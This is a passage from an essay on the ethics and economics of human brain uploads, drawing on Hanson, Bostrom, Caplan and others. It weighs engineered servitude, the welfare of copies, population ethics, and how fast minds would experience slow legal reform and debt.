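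The usual objection is that the same argument would permit breeding humans who love menial work, like the lower castes of *Brave New World*. Petersen replies that every explanation of what is wrong with this either fails or doesn't apply to robots. An Aristotelian might say that the breeder takes away humans' natural way of flourishing, but robots have no natural way of living to lose. A follower of Mill might complain that the servant has simple pleasures in place of friendship, art and philosophy. For Petersen, this is a loss only if the same person would otherwise have had the better life, and adding a contented launderer to the world doesn't replace a philosopher. He admits that this raises unsolved problems about creating new people.

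Petersen's reply to the Aristotelian doesn't work for uploads, because they have human minds and probably most human needs. His defence also requires the designer to start from scratch. He says that turning an existing person's desires into servile ones she would have rejected is "uncontroversially wrong". Suppose the firm edits the lawyer's file before starting the copy, so that the copy loves drafting contracts and never misses her husband. If the copy is the signer, and she would have rejected the change, the firm has done what Petersen condemns. If the copy is a new person, his defence may cover the edit, but the firm can't rely on the lawyer's consent, because the copy didn't sign the contract.

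The lawyer could also consent to having the copy's mind edited. A contributor to *Superintelligence 18* expects that when wages are low, people facing starvation will accept extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a guarantee against abject pain. Consent given to avoid starvation is weak, and the lawyer, who would not be edited, would again be agreeing on the copy's behalf.

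In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen imagines the "Person-o-Matic", a machine that can build an artificial person to almost any specification, from metal or human-like DNA. Bradley and Saad answer that nobody could make Emma this way. Her makers would have to shape her values by trial and error, deceiving her and erasing her memories, and she could not have agreed in advance to a process that produces her agreement. An upload would be easier to shape, because it would begin as a sane adult, whereas Emma begins as an incoherent blend of brain scans from thousands of people. But a firm that edits the lawyer's values will still make mistakes, and some copies will have to live with them.

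### Self-respect and autonomy

Bradley and Saad also discuss a case from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Sun Probe is a conscious scientific instrument that wants above all to dive into the Sun and send back what it learns. It knows that its makers gave it this wish and is delighted to have it. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe's willingness to die for it shows a lack of self-respect, which would make it wrong to build Sun Probe.

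The short-lived copies in Hanson's scenario would often have tasks far more trivial than studying the Sun. Is a copy that happily ends after drafting one contract another Sun Probe? If the copy is a separate person, it gives up its whole life for a document, but if it is a branch of a lawyer who goes on living, it might reasonably think it loses only an afternoon.

Bales thinks that even happy servants who live long lives raise a problem. He assumes conditions that favour their makers: the servants enjoy their work, may leave at any time, and came into existence already wanting to serve. But all their wishes are connected with serving, and follow from ours. He compares them to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems to lack self-respect, and so some autonomy, or control over her own life. Bales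 argues that a servant with no independent wishes has even less autonomy, and that we have a strong though not decisive reason not to make one.

The servant's makers could reply that it would not exist without this design, so they haven't made it worse off. Bales answers that we can wrong people without making them worse off. His example is a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room, because he thinks she should eat something healthier.

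Bales worries that autonomy might matter only because of something peculiar to human psychology or culture, so his argument might not apply to AI. The worry has little force for uploads, which start with a human psychology. But ordinary uploads would also have friends, grudges and favourite songs, so few would be servants in his sense. He accepts that we could make minds that serve us to some extent without impairing their autonomy, if they have many other desires and can change them. His argument therefore counts strongly against editing away everything in the lawyer that doesn't help her work, but much less against making a copy that simply likes its job.

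### Is picking a willing person any different?

Caplan expects employers to copy people who are already docile, so they wouldn't need to make anyone docile. Bales discusses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele that applies to the choice between these two methods. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth isn't, so the dean hypnotises her until she is Ann's psychological twin. The two now want the same things, but most people will think that only Ann's wishes are really her own. A firm that copies a willing lawyer has chosen someone like Ann, while editing a reluctant lawyer to make her willing is like hypnotising Beth.

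Picking a willing lawyer to copy has advantages. The firm doesn't alter anybody, the lawyers it turns down carry on with their lives, and the one it chooses can point to her own life to explain why she likes the work. But some people are willing because others have taught them to expect very little. Hill's deferential wife might volunteer for ten years' service without the firm having to change her.

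Bales also objects to giving a being desires because they suit its maker, whatever those desires are. The lawyer's love of contracts came from her upbringing, but the firm copied it because it was profitable. If the copy is a branch of her, its desires also came from that upbringing, which is unobjectionable. If it is a new person, it has them because the firm chose her file, which is closer to what Bales condemns, though nobody invented the desires for the firm's benefit.

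The difference between picking and engineering shrinks further when the firm picks among copies, because repeated picking can produce a large change without editing any mind. Suppose people's contentment with service follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. A firm gives 1,000 copies of one lawyer slightly different first months, which spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and keeps the most contented copy. That copy will typically score about 3.2 points above the copies' average. Suppose the firm does this for ten rounds, copying the winner of each round to start the next. If the gains last, the final copy will be about 32 points more contented than the lawyer, which is more than two standard deviations of ordinary human variation.

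The firm will also have rejected 9,990 copies. If these are distinct persons, Bradley and Saad would call deleting them wrongful destruction. They also argue that benefits to one copy can't make up for wrongs to another, so the winner's contentment wouldn't excuse the deletions.

Chomanski argues that criminal law should not stop people from creating AI servants with humanlike moral status, except perhaps extremely servile ones, although making them may well be immoral. With uploads, a ban on editing alone would achieve little, because firms could get the same result through selection. A government could instead make the firm pay to keep every rejected copy running at a thousandth of full speed. At 0.1 each, the lump sum from the earlier debt example, this would cost 999. If the firm then made a million copies of the selected upload, the cost would be about 0.001 per copy. The rule would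 therefore hardly discourage selection, but it would keep the rejected copies alive.

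## Could a life of constant work at subsistence be worth living?

Keeping a rejected copy alive benefits it only if its life is worth living. The same is true of the copies that get the job, which would spend most of their waking hours working for pay that covers little more than their computing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that most of them would find their lives worth living.

Most humans in history lived near subsistence, so anyone who thinks poverty alone ruins a life has to say that most human lives were not worth living. Poor uploads would also live in comfort, free of hunger and sickness. Econlib quotes the book as claiming that automation would leave most uploads with jobs that are at least modestly challenging, and that being poor would hurt less where nearly everyone is poor. Uploads would descend from people who like hard work. Hanson expects them to be less neurotic than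 people today and more often married and religious, because such people are more productive. He adds that productive people tend to be happier.

Caplan's reply about the middle-class parent shows why the historical argument backfires, since a condition can be common and still be bad. Poor people also do not share the romantic view that some others have of poverty, according to survey data in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017). But the people in those surveys often face hunger and illness as well as low income. If uploads escape both hunger and illness, we can learn little about their lives from the surveys or from the medieval peasant. Hanson's case therefore rests mainly on uploads living comfortably and liking work.

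A contributor to an exchange in *Superintelligence 18* suggests that once pain and cold are gone, there may be a limit to how much pleasure anyone can get from luxurious surroundings. If so, an upload's happiness will depend mostly on the work itself.

### Alexander's objection

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts most of Hanson's predictions about an upload economy but doesn't share his calm about them. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, he notes that *Brave New World* also has low crime, plenty of food and full employment. He concedes that a utilitarian will struggle to object to people who happily work eighteen hours a day because employers selected them for it. But he thinks we value more than comfort and contentment, and he is willing to defend our other values even if they are provincial.

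Alexander is more afraid that employers would go beyond selecting workers and alter their minds. Stimulants help people concentrate today but do some harm to their bodies. Uploads have no bodies to damage, and employers could restore any mind that went wrong from a backup, so they might keep every worker permanently on the equivalent of a very good stimulant. Other changes could remove sexual desire. Alexander imagines workers who never think, or want to think, about anything except their task. He isn't sure what it would mean to call them conscious, because they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

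Hanson replies, in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, that such workers would not be very good at their jobs. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Love and friendship help people build the relationships that careers depend on. Alexander himself has a demanding full-time job and writes long essays in his spare time, which makes him the kind of person an upload economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is". Breaks also raise output. According to the book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and rest restores it at 1 per cent a minute, so a worker should rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, or a little over an hour in a twelve-hour day.

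This is a good answer for uploads who work as lawyers and managers, at least while nobody knows how to improve on the human brain. But it implies that uploads will keep their daydreams and friendships only while these are profitable. An upload who checks invoices may need neither, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

### Wanting to live and living well

Hanson says uploads would find their lives worth living, largely on the evidence that they would choose to go on living and to make more copies. The selection behind his wage forecast acts on those choices, not directly on how uploads feel.

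An upload might spend fifteen of its sixteen waking hours drafting contracts, always afraid of falling behind. In the last hour, its relatives congratulate it and it feels relieved. If each working hour scores −2 for welfare and the last hour scores +6, the day totals −24. The firm then asks the upload whether it wants to carry on, and it says yes every time, because it dreads ending, doesn't want to let its family down, and feels better at that moment than it has all day. Its answer is sincere, and nobody has threatened it. A hedonist will still say that each extra day makes its life worse. A desire theorist may disagree, because the upload is getting what it wants, although some desire theorists would ignore a wish that exists only because of fear.

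Animals can want something more without enjoying it more. In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards* (2003), Peciña and colleagues tested mice with unusually high levels of dopamine, a chemical that helps drive motivation. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice, but their facial reactions to the taste of sugar showed no extra pleasure. In a post that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson notes a similar gap in people, who expect to choose money over sleep, leisure and time with friends even when they also expect the choice to make them less happy.

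Still, a wish to go on living is some evidence of a good life. Suppose 1,000 people could work as uploads, and half would enjoy the life while half would hate it. If all 500 of the happy ones chose to continue, along with 50 of the unhappy ones who feared dying more than they hated the work, about 91 per cent of those who chose to continue would be happy.

Competition can make this evidence unreliable. Suppose the happy uploads insist on a surplus of 3, because they want to buy things they enjoy, while the frightened ones will settle for 1. With running costs of 10 and debt payments of 2, the happy ones stop making copies when the wage falls to 15, and the frightened ones continue until it falls to 13. Before long, almost every new copy descends from a frightened upload, and all of these copies say they want to live. But if the happy uploads love the work so much that they need no surplus,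 most new copies will descend from them instead.

Uploads could at least choose with better information than humans have. Hanson expects them to watch older copies of themselves in the same job, and usually to have a right to suicide. This would help an upload that is miserable and knows it wants to stop, but not the contract drafter, whose older copies would also say yes every evening.

### Do happy workers produce more?

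If happy uploads get more done, competition will favour them even if nobody cares how they feel. The best evidence comes from experiments on humans. In *Happiness and Productivity* (2015), the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi gave over 700 people, mostly students, ten minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and paid them for each correct answer. In one experiment, some participants, chosen at random, first watched a comedy clip. In another, a random group got chocolate, fruit and drinks. Choosing at random should have evened out differences in talent. The people they cheered up produced about 12 per cent more, working faster but no more accurately.

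A fourth part of the research found that students who had recently lost a relative or had serious illness in the family were less happy and solved fewer sums. This is weaker evidence, because bereavement affects people in other ways besides lowering their mood, but it concerns real misfortune rather than a small treat such as chocolate.

In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2023), Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward followed about 1,800 sales staff at eleven call centres of the British telecoms company BT for six months. Each week, the staff reported their mood by clicking on one of five faces. Good sales can also improve mood, so simply comparing the two would not show which caused the other. The researchers therefore used changes in mood caused by the weather, since gloomy days lowered mood more in buildings where staff could see more of the sky.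 Better moods led to more sales, mainly because staff turned more of their calls into sales. They also made slightly more calls an hour, but did not work longer hours. The University of Oxford put the gain from being happy at 13 per cent when it announced the results.

An advantage of 12 or 13 per cent would matter a lot where firms compete on cost. Copying could also make cheerfulness much cheaper to produce, which is probably a better reason to expect uploads to be happy than anything in the history of human poverty. An employer of humans gains nothing by showing each worker a ten-minute comedy before a ten-minute task, but an employer of uploads can show the clip to one upload and then make a thousand copies. If the good mood lasts through the task, the employer gets the output of 120 extra workers for ten minutes of one upload's time.

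But the people in both studies were free to take it easy. The students decided how hard to work for their pay, and the sales staff decided how much charm to put into a call. Good moods seem to have made them try harder. An upload that will suffer pain for missing its target is already trying hard, so improving its mood may add much less. The studies also compared better and worse moods only among people who didn't fear for their lives, so they don't show whether joy produces more than terror.

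On cotton plantations, coercion may have raised output by as much as 50 per cent. If an owner could get even half that gain from uploads doing dull work, restarted each morning so that terror never wore them out, he would choose coercion over a 12 per cent gain from happiness. The experiments therefore support Hanson's optimism about free uploads, particularly those whose work involves charm or judgement, but give little reason for similar optimism about enslaved ones.

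### Would competition preserve enjoyment?

This evidence applies to uploads only if their moods work as ours do. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, doubts that we can rely on this. People around the world are fairly happy. They rate themselves at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and their recent moods average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could easily change an upload's mood. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood made uploads most productive.

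Nobody knows which mood would make an upload most productive. Bostrom suggests that humans may be more cheerful than their work requires, because a cheerful person looks healthy and successful and so makes friends. An employer who can inspect an upload's record doesn't need cheerfulness as a sign of quality. For most jobs, the best worker might be one who is anxiously fixated on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines somebody on a steep treadmill, gasping for air, whose next break is 49 years away and will also be their death. He says only that we can't rule this out, not that he expects it. We also can't rule out that joyful eagerness is the most productive state, in which case an upload economy could be close to paradise.

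*The Future of Human Evolution* extends the worry from moods to everything people do for its own sake. In its "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, conscious workers do drab, repetitive tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Music and jokes might survive because, like a peacock's tail, they show off qualities that are hard to fake, but Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without sex. Auditors could verify a mind's qualities directly, which would make displays unnecessary. And some displays, such as gang violence, would not make life any better if they survived.

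Hanson is more hopeful. He expects love and romance to persist, and thinks uploads are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, because brains are too complex to redesign. But he expects some inclinations to weaken, such as those towards art, sex and parenting. An objective-list theorist would count all three as serious losses even if the uploads never missed them.

Hobbies could become rare even if the people who have them survive. Bostrom distinguishes an agent that loses its resources from one that only becomes a smaller part of a growing population. An upload with savings might go on painting for centuries while its share of the population falls towards zero. This would be bad for the average upload, though it wouldn't harm the painter.

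Who controls an upload's feelings may matter more than any of this. Alexander notes that giving an upload a switch for its brain's reward centre would take a few lines of code. An upload that controlled its own switch could feel wonderful at any time, though it might then do very little work. Alexander thinks an upload whose boss controlled the switch would be worse off than a slave. Bostrom suggests keeping a way to intervene if things go badly, and a way for uploads to end their lives if life permanently becomes worse than nothing. The second safeguard would not protect the contract drafter, which would never choose to end its life.

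### Copies that last an hour

Most working uploads in Hanson's scenario would be created for a task, often about an hour long, and would end or retire when they finished it, so they wouldn't face decades of drudgery. For example, an uploaded lawyer might copy herself to check a contract, and an hour later the copy would send her its notes and stop running. This raises the question of whether somebody has died.

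In Hanson's view, an upload would see such a copy as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Something like this already happens in hospitals. A patient under a sedative such as midazolam may talk to the doctor throughout a procedure and later recall nothing, and nobody thinks that a person has died. But the patient's mind continues after the sedative wears off, while the copy's mind ends. The lawyer also has nothing to forget, because she spent that hour doing something else.

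If the copy is a branch of the lawyer, it loses about an hour of thoughts, but if it is a separate person, it dies an hour after it came into being, with a mature mind that could have lasted for centuries. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that this could be a large deprivation, and unfair when others live out long lives. They add that if death is bad in itself, and not just for what one misses, rapid turnover increases the harm per year lived. A computer that runs one-hour copies without a break runs 8,760 in a year. Even if each ending were only as bad as one bad day, together they would be as bad as 24 years of bad days.

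How the copy feels about ending matters whether or not it is a separate person. A copy that thinks of itself as the lawyer will spend its last minutes tidying its notes, but one that has come to think of itself as somebody else may spend them in dread. Families will prefer to make the first kind. That reduces fear, but it doesn't show whether the copy loses anything by ending, just as a wish to live doesn't show whether a life is good.

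Deletion may also be avoidable. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so someone could store a copy when its task ends instead of deleting it. The copy's life would continue only if someone eventually ran it again.

An hour's pleasure and pain count no matter which upload experiences them. Alexander describes an employer who gives one upload a holiday every day. Each morning he makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and works cheerfully, although 99.9 per cent of the uploads are at work at any moment. Suppose that the holidaymaker enjoys sixteen waking hours a day at +3 each, for a total of 48. If an hour's work is worth −1 to a copy, the copies' total for the day is −24,000. If it is worth +0.5, their total is +12,000. The holidays add almost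 nothing to the overall total, but they are all that a copy remembers when asked whether its life is good.

Alexander also suggests a way for copies to afford retirement. A thousand copies with savings of 10 each could pool them, choose one copy at random to keep all the money, and let the others end. If running at full speed costs 10 a year and interest is 5 per cent, a copy on its own would receive 0.5 a year, enough to run at a twentieth of full speed. The chosen copy would receive 500 a year, fifty times its running cost. Copies who think of themselves as one person would see this as buying that person a well-funded retirement, but if they are a thousand people, 999 of them die so that one can retire.

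### A thousand poor uploads or ten rich people?

If each of these lives is slightly worth living, is it good that there are so many? Population ethics studies such questions by comparing outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Suppose we could support either 1,000 uploads, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, or ten people, each with a lifetime welfare of 80, where zero again means a life that is neither good nor bad.

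The total view adds up everyone's welfare. The uploads have 1,000 between them and the ten people have 800, so on this view the world with the uploads is better. The average view divides the total by the number of people, so the world with the ten people is better, with an average of 80 compared with 1 for the uploads.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit objects that, on the total view, enough lives barely worth living would be better than the rich lives, however good those are. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In the example, 801 uploads would be enough. If each of the ten had a welfare of 8,000, it would take 80,001 uploads, which an upload economy might produce in a morning.

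The average view avoids this, but it implies that adding a happy upload with a welfare of 60 to the ten people makes the world worse, even though doing so harms nobody. It also implies that if everyone alive had a welfare of −50, adding suffering people with a welfare of −40 would make the world better.

*For The People Who Are Still Alive* applies something close to the average view to one person's future selves. Its author wants the largest possible proportion of them to be happy, and isn't interested in having more of them. By that standard, a lawyer with a welfare of 60 who makes 999 copies with a welfare of 1 each has done badly by herself, even if all of them are glad to exist.

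Hanson's usual test is how many creatures find their lives worth living. This resembles the total view but ignores how good each life is. If each of the 1,000 uploads had a welfare of only 0.1, their total would be 100, which is less than the total for the other group of 10. The uploads would then be the worse outcome on the total view but still the better one on a head count.

Hanson gave a broader verdict in his answers to Caplan, published by Econlib (2016). On a scale where 0 is the worst future and 10 the best, he gave a 2 to a future in which humanity continues without any AI until it naturally dies out. He gave a 5 to a future that reaches the age of uploads, partly because it would have a decent chance of continuing further. If biological humans then died out within a year, he would lower this rating only to 4.9. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever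 happened, and that an infinite number of uploads would not make up for it. Hanson answered that losing 0.1 is a huge harm when the value of the whole future is huge. They disagree about consciousness as well as population ethics, because Caplan thinks that uploads would feel nothing.

The total view also requires more precise knowledge of welfare than we are likely to have. If the uploads' lives are a little worse than we thought, and score −1 instead of 1, their total falls from 1,000 to −1,000. If 990 of them score 1 and the other ten are miserable, at −50, their total is 490, which is lower than the total for the ten rich people.

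Some philosophers would object to those ten miserable lives whatever the total. Shulman and Bostrom discuss views on which we have no duty to create happy people but a strong duty not to create people whose lives are bad. On these views, the 990 mildly good lives give us no reason to create the uploads, while the ten bad ones give us a strong reason not to. These views are about whether to create someone, and once the uploads exist, their welfare counts like anyone else's.

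The example also makes uploads look harder to please than they may be. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a digital mind could have a very good life for very little money. Virtual goods cost less than houses and cars. Human pleasures fade through boredom and depend on hunger or status, but a designer might relax these limits in a digital mind. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole future in a fire within moments but gains little from any one meal. They think that if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce.

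Suppose that spending 2 per cent more on each upload would raise its welfare from 1 to 40. The same budget would then support 980 uploads with a total welfare of 39,200, which is better than both of the original options on the total view. An employer might still choose 1,000 lives that are barely worth living, because he would bear the extra cost and the uploads would get the benefit. Unless happier uploads produce at least 2 per cent more, competition will push him towards the cheaper ones. If the happiness experiments apply to uploads, he would profit from the extra spending.

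Human uploads might not be able to reach such heights. They would inherit our capacity for boredom and pain, and Shulman and Bostrom note that radically changing a human mind might destroy the person's identity or other things we value. But an upload could probably enjoy a few more hours off without such a change.

### Four lives compared

The table compares a free upload worker with a human who lives on investments in the upload economy, with the lawyer the upload was copied from, and with a low-paid worker in a rich country today.

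| | Upload worker | Owner of capital | Original | Low-paid worker today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Running cost and a little more | Grows almost as fast as the economy | A lawyer's salary, until copies undercut it | Low, but usually above bare survival |
| Leisure | About four waking hours a day; none for most one-hour copies | As much as they like | Evenings, weekends and holidays | Roughly like other workers' |
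| Security | May lose its computer if it can't pay | Good, barring war or seizure | Savings and a home, but a threatened career | May lose a job or home |
| Freedom | Depends on who controls its computer | Wide | Can change jobs or live on savings | Can quit, but may have few alternatives |
| Health | No disease or injury | A human body and the best medicine | A human body | A human body, often with more illness |

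The leisure gap between today's worker and an upload that works twelve hours a day is smaller than "constant work" suggests. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that average weekly hours in the rich world fell from over 60 in the late nineteenth century to under 40 today, and that the typical American spends a third of waking hours on leisure and sports. The upload works 84 hours a week. If it sleeps eight hours a day, it has four left, or a quarter of its waking time, and it doesn't have to commute, cook or clean. A copy that exists only to work, however, has no free time.

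An upload's income looks worst when compared with its owner's. Alexander imagines humans who spend more on a cheeseburger than it would cost to keep thousands of uploads in luxury for their whole lives. An upload would know that the woman who agreed to its creation had an easier life, though it may rarely meet a human, and Hanson may be right that poverty hurts less when one's neighbours are equally poor.

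The upload's clearest advantages over a low-paid worker today are health and comfort, and its clearest disadvantage is insecurity. A shop assistant who loses her job may lose her flat. As an upload, she would have a body that never hurts and a beautiful place to spend her evenings, but someone else would own the hardware she runs on, and falling behind with the bills could end her life. Someone who is often hungry or ill might still reasonably prefer to be a free upload with work they enjoy.

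## How long does social reform take for a mind that runs fast?

The faster an upload runs, the longer it waits for the law to improve its working conditions, because its subjective time is calendar time multiplied by its speed factor, k. At k = 260, the figure from Hanson's 1994 example, one calendar day lasts an upload about eight and a half months. At k = 1,000, which he later treated as typical, a day lasts about 2.7 years. A human who takes ten seconds to answer a question keeps such an upload waiting for nearly three hours, and an office that closes on Friday evening and reopens on Monday morning is closed for about seven subjective years.

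### Why run a worker so fast?

Thinking faster would cost more per hour but probably not more per thought. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reasons that a brain does a great many slow things at once, so electronic hardware could imitate it at up to perhaps a million times human speed, with costs roughly proportional to speed. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, gives the arithmetic. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second. If software needs 10,000 of those switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it can still run about a million times faster than the neuron. Expensive energy or cooling would lower this ceiling. (The Fudan simulation would have to run 120,000 times faster just to reach k = 1,000.)

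Suppose an upload costs 10 a year to run at human speed. At 1,000 times that speed (k = 1,000), it costs 10,000 a year and does a thousand years of work in that time. A thousand copies at human speed would cost the same and work as many hours, so an employer will choose the fast upload only if one fast mind is more useful than many slow ones.

Speed would often be an advantage. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* points out that someone with years to work on a problem will beat someone with a day. A thousand slow lawyers can't make up the difference if each step of the argument depends on the one before. Hanson's post adds that firms will want speed when they are racing a rival, or in negotiations, where the faster side can out-think the slower. A fast mind can also do two linked jobs itself instead of explaining one to a colleague. He thinks it would be tempting to have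 one very fast upload write all of a large program, or fill the top thousand management posts in a big organisation. Even ordinary workers might sleep and take their holidays at high speed, so they miss less calendar time at work.

Other pressures hold speeds down. Uploads who talk to each other a lot need similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to bunch at a few standards, each about eight times the last. A signal takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which an upload at k = 1,000 experiences as a tenth of a second. Conversation becomes awkward at much greater distances or much higher speeds. In a fast-growing economy, uploads running much slower than k = 1,000 would see their jobs change before their careers ended.

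The earliest uploads would have less use for speed. In his 1994 paper, Hanson notes that most of their colleagues would be human and most of the machinery around them would be built for human reaction times. In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, the first uploads run near human speed, but typical speeds shift early on to within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. They may then fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

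Some of this speed may benefit nobody. Hanson lists "overly fast ems" among the likely market failures of an upload economy, and competition between negotiators may be one cause. If a firm doubles the speed of its negotiator, its rival will do the same, and both will pay for twice as much thinking to reach much the same bargain.

### Abolition at upload speed

In 1787 British campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire. The act made most of the people it freed keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", largely without pay. Apprenticeship ended in 1838, 51 years after the society was founded.

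| | Calendar years | Subjective years at k = 260 | Subjective years at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court case | 2 | 520 | 2,000 |
| An election cycle | 4 | 1,040 | 4,000 |
| From the 1833 act to the end of apprenticeship | 5 | 1,300 | 5,000 |
| From the first campaign to the ban on the trade | 20 | 5,200 | 20,000 |
| The whole reform | 51 | 13,260 | 51,000 |

An upload at k = 1,000 would spend roughly as long in the apprenticeship stage alone as people have had writing, about 5,000 years, and all of it after Parliament had decided that slavery should end. The act had originally given field workers a six-year apprenticeship. Legislators often agree to a transition of this kind because a few years seem short enough to accept in exchange for a deal. Even emergency procedures would be too slow. If a judge ordered an employer to stop hurting an upload within 24 hours of its complaint, the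 upload could endure up to another 2.7 years of harm before the deadline.

No single upload would work through all 51,000 years, though. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson puts an upload's useful career at perhaps a subjective century, which is about five weeks of calendar time at k = 1,000. A two-year court case would span twenty such careers, and the British reform about 500.

High speed also doesn't increase the total subjective time that uploads spend under bad laws, if the amount of hardware stays the same. A thousand uploads at human speed would live through 51,000 years in total before the reform, and so would a line of fast uploads working one after another on the same hardware. (Whether subjective years are the right thing to add up is a separate question.) But many of the thousand slow uploads could be free for the second half of their careers, while about 500 fast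 uploads would come and go before the reform, and only their successors would work under the new law.

Speed would also make campaigning harder. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his autobiography in 1789 and travelled around Britain to promote it. A fast upload could do something similar only by slowing to human speed. During an hour's talk, its friends who stayed at full speed would live through six weeks.

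### Who makes the rules?

These waits are long only because slow people hold the power to change the rules. If uploads at k = 1,000 had their own courts and parliament running at the same speed, they would finish a two-year case in under 18 hours and hold an election every day and a half. They could complete a 51-year campaign in less than three weeks, so a system of slavery might begin and end within a single month of human time.

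The *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* suggests that the whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Even one year at k = 1,000 would give uploads enough subjective time for nearly twenty successive campaigns as long as Britain's. But they might not use the time well. For them, an economy that doubles every month would double only once every 83 years, and Hanson expects their world to feel more stable than ours. Stability is welcome if the laws are good, but many farming economies, which took about a thousand years to double, kept slaves for most of that time.

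Such a short era is also hard to reconcile with the figure of 51,000 years. If the era ends after two years, a human reform that needs 51 years never arrives, and uploads at k = 1,000 live under the old rules for at most 2,000 subjective years. Uploads would wait 51,000 years only if they ran fast in a world where everything else changed slowly, as Caplan expects. They would have less reason to run fast in such a world, because they would spend more of their time dealing with humans. The long wait could still happen in some industries. A software company might employ only fast uploads, who rarely need to speak to a human, while humans own the company and write the laws it operates under.

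Caplan argues in Econlib (2016) that humans will stay in charge of politics and business if uploads are psychologically robot-like. If uploads are like us, he thinks they would develop a separate identity and their own social networks within a few generations, and that violent conflict with humans would probably follow. At k = 1,000, a 25-year generation lasts about nine calendar days. On this view, only the docile uploads would have to wait for humans to reform the law, and they are the least likely to ask for reform, while the others might act before the law changes.

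Caplan's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that uploads seize human wealth within a year seems too high at k = 1,000. It requires about a hundred generations in a year, but this speed allows only forty. With the same 0.5 per cent risk per generation, the chance is about 18 per cent, which is still high enough to give humans a selfish reason to share power early.

Hanson's 1994 advice was to integrate uploads into ordinary society, because revolts tend to come from groups that live apart. Differences in speed make this difficult, since it is hard to befriend somebody who takes hours to finish a sentence. They also complicate voting. Hanson thinks one vote for each upload would work badly, probably in part because the money that runs one upload at k = 1,000 could run a million at a thousandth of human speed, so a faction could cheaply create an electorate. He considers votes weighted by speed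 more feasible, though they would require intrusive monitoring. But if cost is proportional to speed, this comes close to giving people votes in proportion to what they spend on hardware. If ten billion humans shared a government with a billion uploads at k = 1,000, humans would have 91 per cent of the votes with one vote each and 1 per cent with votes weighted by speed, so either rule would let one group control the other.

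Uploads who govern themselves would still be unequal, because managers would often run faster than their staff. A manager at the next standard speed, about 8,000 times human speed, would have eight days to prepare for each day a worker at 1,000 lived through. Hanson expects strong central rule to be more feasible among uploads, partly because leaders can run faster than everyone else. Workers would get quick decisions, but they might find it almost impossible to win an argument with leaders who had so much more time to prepare.

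### When the upload is the slow one

A poor upload may have the opposite problem and run very slowly. At a thousandth of human speed, it would experience the 51 years of the British reform as 19 days. This could be a good way to wait for better laws. At a running cost of 0.01 a year, 51 years would cost about 0.5, so even a worker who left a bad job with tiny savings could afford to do this.

The danger is that other things would change just as quickly. A 30-day deadline to appeal a court ruling would give the upload 43 minutes. Eleven months would pass while it slept for eight hours, and in that time its landlord could raise the rent on its computer, win a judgment for the arrears and sell the machine. A society of fast uploads would be even harder to keep up with, since the entire era in Hanson's scenario would last between 9 and 18 hours for the slow upload. A war or revolution could therefore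 kill a retired upload after little subjective time, long before its savings ran out.

Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing down saves an upload money only up to a point. An upload at half speed needs about half as much computing but just as much memory to store its mind, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Hanson used estimates of the brain's computing and memory to put this point between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle guess of one ten-billionth. Grace remarks that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying." An upload at the middle speed would have experienced about a year since the universe began. A thousand calendar years would feel to it like three seconds.

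Reason's review mentions an alternative in which an upload is in storage most of the time and wakes now and then to see what has happened. It would have some normal hours to read its post, but it would depend on somebody else to wake it. If votes were weighted by speed, an upload running at a thousandth of human speed would have only a thousandth of a human's vote to protect either arrangement.

### Debt at high speed

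How speed changes the length of a debt depends on which quantities grow with it. In the earlier example, a debt of 20 at 10 per cent interest took about 5 years to repay from a surplus of 5 a year. At k = 1,000 the upload earns its surplus a thousand times faster, or 5,000 a calendar year.

| What grows with speed | Debt | Yearly interest rate | Calendar term | Subjective term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
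| Debt and earnings | 20,000 | 10% | 5.1 years | 5,100 years |
| Earnings only | 20 | 10% | 1.5 days | 4 years |
| Earnings and interest rate | 20 | 10,000% | 1.9 days | 5.1 years |

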